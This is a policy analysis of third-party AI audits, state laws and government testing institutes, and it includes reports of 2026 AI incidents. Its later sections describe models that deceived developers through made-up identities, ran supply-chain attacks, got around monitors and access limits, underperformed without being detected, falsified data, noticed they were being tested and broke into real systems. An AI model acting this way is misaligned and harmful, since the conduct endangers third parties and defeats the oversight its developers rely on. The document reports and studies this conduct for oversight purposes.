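Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It covers the same large developers as the California and New York acts. An independent auditor has to determine whether a developer complied with section 10, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue a transparency report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of risk from internal use. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to review them.

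The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where it covers matters such as planning the work and collecting enough evidence. Such standards can help an auditor decide how many records to sample, but not whether forty tasks are enough to measure hacking ability or how much effort the developer should have put into elicitation.

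The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state office has to approve the choice. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accountancy firm could qualify with the help of a few specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can drop an auditor that finds many problems and hire a more lenient one the next year. The act doesn't limit how long one firm can serve as auditor, and it doesn't stop the firm's staff from joining the developer afterwards.

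Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of any documents the developer published. Test logs and transcripts should count as materials. The developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The act doesn't mention access to the models, so an auditor might need the developer's agreement to rerun the forty cyber tasks.

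The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their method and the kind of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

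Officials therefore get the same version as the public. They can request access to the report, but the developer can keep its redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through a lawsuit. This is a poor arrangement for an office with few specialists, because an auditor's doubts about a biology test, for example, may be both the most useful part of the report and the easiest for a company to justify removing.

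A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work. It sets deadlines for hiring the auditor and publishing the report but not for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### California's voluntary verifiers and compulsory register

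California's SB 813 creates a special status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, calling them "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the application process, but sets no date for approving the first organisation.

An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, which resembles the licensing plan in the federal FRONTIER Act. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for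 legal compliance and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. The final law includes neither the commission nor the standards.

A developer can choose any approved verifier and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The verifier should have no "operational or management dependence" on the developer. The EU Code's definition of independence also rules out financial dependence. California's agency only has to consider whether a verifier keeps financial relationships from influencing its judgement, so a firm that earned most of its income from one developer could argue that this income doesn't influence its judgement.

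The law gives verifiers no right of access to models or records, so their access depends on their contract with the developer. Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The report doesn't have to include what the verifier found at any company. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, and nothing in the text requires a developer to hire a verifier.

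The companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without being on it. SB 813 uses this term for audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would probably count.

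Registered auditors can't audit their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in what is being audited. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

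An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The Commission's rules for its own experts also set no waiting period.

### Following the framework and getting the right result

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work as intended. Even a process that works as intended can produce an incorrect evaluation score.

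Suppose the developer of the invented cyber test follows the more exact framework. It tests the final version of the model with safeguards off and allows ten tries at each task. The model solves 7 of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%, just under the 20% at which the developer must call in an outside team. An auditor compares the framework with the test log, finds no deviation and reports that the developer complied.

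However, the harness deleted the model's older messages whenever its history grew too long, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games. Without this fault, the invented model would have solved 12 tasks, or 30%, and the developer would have had to bring in the outside team. The auditor's conclusion was correct even though the test result was misleading.

| Question | What the auditor does | Does SB 315 require it? |
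|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the test it promised? | Compares the framework with the test log | Yes |
| Does the reported score match the records? | Recounts the results and looks for missing runs | Probably, because a false score could break the ban on misleading statements |
| Does the score show what the model can do? | Reads transcripts, improves the harness and reruns the test | Not clearly |

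An ordinary auditor could do most of the recount, since tracing a published number back to the original records is routine work in accounting. The recount would catch a developer that invented a result or left out a bad run. Finding the fault in the harness takes an external evaluator's skills and perhaps access to the model.

An audit also can't make a promise of "appropriate testing" precise. SB 53 already gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, and annual audits could strengthen it, because a company's deviations from its framework will appear in a published report.

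### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an auditing scheme in which auditors would verify a company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. The auditors could choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels the auditor depends more on what the company tells it. The statements in the last column apply the levels to the invented developer.

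| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company, with a focus on one system | "On the information we received, this model scored 17.5% under these conditions." |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | "The company's records support the score, and we found no serious weakness in how it used the result." |
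| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, and an examination of all the relevant systems, processes and risks | "We checked the company's other models and its internal use of them too, and took little on trust." |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception | "The company did not deceive us about anything that would change our conclusion." |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

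The Illinois audit doesn't clearly match any level on this scale. It covers the whole company's compliance and internal controls, as an AAL-2 audit might, but an auditor could complete it without testing a model. The act requires the auditor to describe its method and the information it reviewed, which would help a reader estimate how much assurance the audit provides, though a stated level would be easier to understand.

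Under the proposal, audit findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed. An annual audit of a company that releases a model every few months will often be out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want major releases and serious incidents to trigger new reviews, with automated monitoring between reviews. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Illinois has no comparable body, and California's register would provide only part of this oversight.

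### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Both states let the audited company choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to have their audits under new rules:

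- The scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-tested a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but re-tests found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the normal spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of individual auditors.

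The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much the central payment would have achieved without the re-tests. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close them.

The comparison with AI holds for the incentives. An AI auditor that wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat, and officials in both cases depend on reports they can't easily check. Officials overseeing AI could also look for the same warning sign. If developers keep reporting scores just below their own thresholds, the state should have someone repeat the tests.

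The comparison with emissions testing is weakest on measurement. Particulates have a legal limit and an established measuring method, so a second engineer can show that the first was wrong. With AI, the developer sets the threshold itself, and two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same model because they used different test harnesses. Re-testing AI is easier in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and run it again under the same settings, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

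Random assignment would also be harder with fewer auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors. If there are perhaps ten AI developers and four qualified auditors, conflicts of interest might leave only one or two auditors to draw from for a given developer. Central payment would be much simpler to adopt. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the act, and the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

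Re-tests would help even on a small scale. Suppose the state picked one audit in five at random and paid another firm to repeat it. An auditor with three clients would have a 49% chance of having at least one audit repeated in a year (1 − 0.8^3), and a 74% chance over two years. That might be enough to make a lenient auditor careful, provided it could lose its right to do audits.

### Boeing's employees as certifiers

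A regulator can also get expert checks by letting a manufacturer's own engineers do them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long authorised some Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

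The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its 2020 final report that the delegation system had created conflicts of interest. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay he judged would have been catastrophic. Some of the employees with FAA authority knew about this but did not report it to the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

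The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but FAA staff didn't receive information that showed how important the changes were. The FAA therefore couldn't sensibly decide how much of the work to delegate.

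A special committee that advised the US Transportation Department found in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective overall and recommended keeping it. Aviation had become very safe while the FAA was delegating a lot of work, so the 737 MAX doesn't show that delegation always fails, although the system did fail on MCAS.

AI regulators have a worse version of the FAA's information problem. An official who receives summaries of thirty evaluations may not know which one to examine more closely, and the people who do know work for the developer. The FAA had its own engineers, binding technical standards and the power to ground aircraft, whereas Illinois's emergency management agency has no comparable standards for AI models and can't stop a release.

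Boeing's certifiers were more like a developer's own safety team than an Illinois auditor. They depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, while an Illinois auditor must come from outside the developer and may have other clients. The safety team's test results make up most of what regulators receive. An outside auditor should at least ask that team privately whether anyone put pressure on it, as Boeing did in its survey.

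### Are there enough auditors?

Few people can audit AI developers, which is a common objection to compulsory audits, but there are also few companies to audit. If ten developers each needed six specialists for three months a year, the audits would take 15 person-years of work annually. A country could manage that, but the field might struggle to, because the same specialists also have offers from developers, the EU's AI Office and the external evaluators that the EU Code requires.

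The late start date gives audit firms time to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the first audits roughly a year and a half after the law's passage. The law should also attract people to auditing, because firms can hire and train with more confidence once they know that large developers must buy audits. Other governments may add to the demand. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told state officials to study the feasibility of independent verification organisations, and that a draft federal bill would require large developers to hire licensed ones.

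Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills form consortia or use subcontractors. They also propose tiered accreditation, with endorsements for particular specialties. This fits the division between the two kinds of checking, because accountants and compliance specialists can examine dates, decisions and records, leaving the few people who can judge a biology test more time to do so. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could win this business, such as METR and Apollo Research, but dividing the work this way makes sense regardless of who gets the contracts.

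The danger is that governments treat the shortage as a reason to accept auditors who can do only the easier part of an audit. Illinois's competence rule requires auditors to have experience hiring experts but doesn't set a minimum number of experts for each audit. Officials could at least use the list of personnel in every report to see who did the work.

### Do audits make companies look safer than they are?

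Critics also worry that an audit will give a company credibility it hasn't earned. This happened under the old system in Gujarat, where auditors reported to the regulator that nearly all plants met the particulate limit when most did not. An AI developer could advertise that it had "passed an independent safety audit" when the auditor had checked only that the developer followed its own framework.

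Limiting what a company can claim from an audit is better than abolishing audits, which would leave officials with only the developer's word. Every published summary could open by stating the audit's scope, such as "We did not rerun any test or assess whether the company's thresholds are safe." Illinois requires the auditor to describe its method in the report, but the developer writes and publishes the high-level summary, which is all that most people will read. A summary that misled readers about catastrophic risk could violate the ban on misleading statements.

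CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have helped developers in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If an approved body had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Such a valuable certificate would have given developers a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is a sensible compromise because a court can consider the audit's quality.

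### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders closer access than either state's law requires. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic unilaterally committed to this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

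Both companies have agreed to hire external auditors under the White House accord, but those auditors don't have to work inside the company, so hiring one would not fulfil the September pledge. Until the European Commission or another authority sets terms for embedded evaluations, the companies largely decide what counts as keeping that pledge. They could make their compliance easier to check by naming the evaluators and publishing the terms of their access, including who can end the arrangement and who can block a report.

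Embedded evaluators could notice things an annual auditor would miss, such as a threshold that changed the day before a release. They could also become like Boeing's certifiers if they spent years among the same colleagues and relied on the company's goodwill to stay. Rotating them would reduce this risk, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee may depend on the company it evaluates for resources. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July, METR investigated the agents' behaviour. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as the attacking agents. Few non-profits could afford $400,000 of access, so refusing it might have meant a much smaller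 investigation. Illinois's ban on financial interests doesn't clearly cover free computing, but an auditor that accepts it should list it as a conflict of interest.

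## Government testing institutes without regulatory power

Governments can also employ evaluators directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models at public expense, often before release. Neither can fine a developer or stop a release, and no law requires developers to give them access, so they test by agreement.

### How the institutes get access

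The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, in its first year. Its current budget is hard to separate from other spending. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions another £500 million in the latest Budget, but that money must also fund AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

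AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. These arrangements can give it much more access than an ordinary user has. In 2026 it tested unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards off and raw reasoning visible. One of its teams has also attacked the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models.

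CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of NIST, the standards agency. It too relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 they published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks. They could test Kimi K3 without its developer's agreement because it has open weights, which anyone can download.

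### What AISI added on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted it to selected partners. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it published a 244-page model card and called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks but launched with less alarm.

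AISI could test the claim on its own tasks, as it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

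With only ten attempts, three of them successful, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in the failed attempts.

These results supported Anthropic's claim but also limited it. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems. An official who saw only the failure might wrongly conclude that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

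AISI could also compare different companies' models, which is hard to do from developers' own reports. It gave Mythos, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten attempts each on "The Last Ones", with the same compute limit.

That result was soon out of date. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos, which AISI tested in May, finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance. Finishing "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to do, is better evidence of improvement. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a regulator that cited "AISI's result for Mythos" would need to specify which one it meant.

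### Two rankings of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, contradicted part of the developer's account. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI supports this with several of its own tests, all run without the usual safeguards.

AISI designed a different test before the release. It gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach anything real. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, and sometimes won trust by making useful contributions to a project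 before submitting malicious code.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives AISI's rates for both models, so the two can be compared.

| What the model did | Who tested it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a monitor that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
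| Attacked a planted system outside its task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than Sol on all three of OpenAI's tests and worse on AISI's. Both organisations could be right, because the tests cover different situations. OpenAI acknowledges that its planted-system test involved only two services and provides little evidence about other tasks. A difference in skill may also explain part of AISI's result, since a less capable model might attempt a supply-chain attack and fail. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often, as well as completing more attacks.

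In AISI's test, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that nobody could get hurt, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence of what Astra would do on the real internet. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model.

According to OpenAI, AISI saw the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the limits were more explicit. AISI later published a rate of 29.2%, so the runs, the instructions or the definition of an attack must have differed, and a regulator with both documents should ask which.

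OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's findings in its system card, but it left them out of the safety overview at the top and gave no AISI rate for Sol. Readers of the card could not have known that the two models ranked in the opposite order on AISI's test. AISI first made this public on 28 September, 25 days after the release, when it published its own account.

### What AISI publishes, and who can act on it

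A voluntary agreement can restrict what a tester publishes, as METR's agreement with OpenAI did. AISI's account of Astra shows that AISI can publish results that embarrass a developer, but it published them after the release, too late to influence the release decision. The delay may have come from AISI's agreement with the developer or just from the extra experiments.

On 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI published results for that model and GPT-6 Astra on "Zero Energy", a harder cyber range with stronger security and no planted route for an attack. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

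AISI listed many limits on this result. The safeguards were off, a Windows security feature didn't work in the simulation, and nobody was defending the network. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The Prime Minister saw the findings before publication, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's security design, used the findings to urge organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to fix flaws within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's admission that none of this advice was new.

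The findings therefore reached people who could defend networks, but neither AISI nor the centre can order OpenAI to change a model. AISI's first report on AI trends was also not meant to recommend policy, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

### Why developers let AISI in

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have favoured testing by AISI because it has no regulatory power. The developer gets an expert opinion and some public credibility without risking a fine, and AISI gets to see models that it has no right to demand.

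Under this arrangement, the European Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026 after "four to five meetings" with the company, although AISI had published its Mythos results in April. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes a press briefing at which a spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. The Commission had not yet decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA or its own digital department would use the model.

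Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA by June. Bertuzzi adds that, after intense lobbying, ENISA and other European authorities got restricted access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. That access would help ENISA warn people about flaws, but it isn't the same as giving the AI Office what it needs to check Anthropic's compliance.

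The Commission's power to impose fines may not be the only reason Anthropic avoided it. AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and had cyber ranges ready. The Commission couldn't compel access until August, and journalists were still asking how it would keep a dangerous model secure. OpenAI's offer also shows that a company may cooperate with a future enforcer, perhaps to gain goodwill or to look better than a rival.

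A regulator that can compel access still needs some cooperation from the company. Suppose a tester finds that the model stops working after 200 steps. An engineer at the company might know the reason and explain it the same afternoon. If the tester works for an authority that could fine the company, the engineer may send the question to a lawyer, who answers it narrowly a week later. The company has obeyed the law, but the test is delayed and its result may be worse.

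A weakness of voluntary access is that the developer decides which models to share, when and for how long. AISI might therefore worry that it would lose access if it published embarrassing findings. The one case so far is mildly reassuring, because AISI published its criticism of Astra in September and had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. But OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny that autumn, and refusing AISI would have looked very bad.

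A developer also has to consider the rest of the government that an institute belongs to. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's advanced models because of their cyber abilities, then lifted them. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens. The Commerce Department, which lifted the controls, is CAISI's parent department. Bertuzzi doesn't report that CAISI's tests led to the controls, but a developer that shows CAISI an alarming result can't assume that only researchers will act on it.

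### How access and time limit the conclusions

Even a developer willing to have its model tested may not give the tester enough access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model.

| Access | What the tester can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with filters off and the model's reasoning visible | Results depend heavily on the tester's prompts, and hidden behaviour is easy to miss |
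| Grey-box | Also train the model on the tester's own data and see some of its internal signals, such as the probabilities behind its answers | The tester could work out trade secrets, such as the model's size |
| White-box | Also examine and change the model's internal state in full | The risk of leaks is highest, and a tester might even be able to reconstruct weights |

The access AISI is known to have had for Astra (a pre-release version, no cyber filters and the raw reasoning) all counts as black-box on this scale. Black-box testing was enough to show that Astra would carry out an attack in a simulation, but it would give much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without the monitors detecting it. A tester who can only read the model's answers and reasoning might miss this too.

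Charnock and colleagues match the three depths of access, each with more background information than the last, to three standards in the EU Code of Practice. They treat black-box access as current best practice, grey-box as the state of the art and white-box as more innovative. They suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box for a big jump in ability, and white-box when a release decision depends on the result. This mapping is their own reading of the Code, but it would give an official something more definite to ask for than "appropriate" access.

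They also propose levels of information that a company could provide. At the lowest level, it might only answer yes or no to questions about its internal tests. For example, METR got a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. A regulator without technical staff could ask for the same statement about every outside test.

Time matters as much as access. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but AISI and the non-profit evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. A short test is therefore still useful if it finds a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model has none.

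Apollo drew this distinction about its own work on Astra. It had three days with the model and could see its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because the testing was so short and because, in about half of its samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

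Longer tests also take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the final version.

### Could a regulator rely on another country's institute?

Other countries could save a great deal of effort by using AISI's results instead of repeating its work. A typical successful run of the "Zero Energy" range cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, but the expertise to build the range was more expensive, and AISI needed help from both a US security company and the National Cyber Security Centre. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to open AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, and AISI already has an agreement to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

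Confidentiality is the main difficulty. A developer that gave UK AISI a model on the understanding that AISI couldn't punish it may object if the results go to the European Commission, which can. If AISI passed them on secretly, it would probably lose access. The developer could agree to the sharing in advance, or the regulator could demand that the developer hand over any report it had received from AISI, which the EU's information requests could cover. The regulator would also have to protect AISI's test questions and any hazardous details as carefully as AISI does. AISI's own security is open to doubt, because it disclosed that in July 2026 some of the agents it was testing took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

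The regulator would also need enough evidence to defend a decision in court. OpenAI responded to the "Zero Energy" results by pointing out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards. To restrict the public model, a foreign regulator would have to show that the results still applied. It would need the exact version, the set-up and the transcripts, and AISI's staff would have to answer questions about them.

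A testing institute can be independent of the developer and still depend on its own government, which may want investment from AI companies or good relations with Washington. The regulator should know who chose the tests, whether ministers can hold back a result, and whether the institute receives money, free computing power or other help from the developer. The regulator also needs another source of evidence in case access to the model ends suddenly, as it did for many users during the US export controls.

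The Commission doesn't intend to rely on others indefinitely. In July it promised to help establish an EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office (European Commission, *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI*, 2026).

Other governments may keep the tester and the enforcer separate but connect them by law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia plans a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing independent checks, while the country's AI Safety Institute does the testing. In the UK, a House of Commons committee wants a new regulator alongside AISI that could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the committee's proposal, under which ministers would decide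 which risks are acceptable and AISI would supply technical evidence.

This would solve the access problem, but developers would know that what they told AISI could reach the regulator, and they might become as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. A rule that gives the regulator test results and transcripts, but not what was said in informal conversations between engineers and testers, could preserve some openness. The rule would need an exception for evidence of serious danger.

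## The 2026 test incidents: what authorities learned, and from whom

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests run by the companies. The incidents are a useful check on disclosure rules because the companies later said what they knew and when, and we can compare those dates with when officials found out. Much of what officials learned came from voluntary announcements and the press.

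### Who knew what, and when

The AI hosting company Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes how OpenAI found that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged seemingly unrelated activity on OpenAI's research network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day. Without the activity on its research network, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection, although Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI address in its investigation.

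It is unclear when any government first knew about the incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but does not name the authorities or give dates.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as it explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The break-ins involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment. Anthropic notified Irregular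 and the three organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Anthropic's account doesn't mention informing any authority.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and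 Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI attributed the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. On 16 September, six days after the email, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare breach was not among them, probably because the framework sets a slower process for cases affecting third parties.

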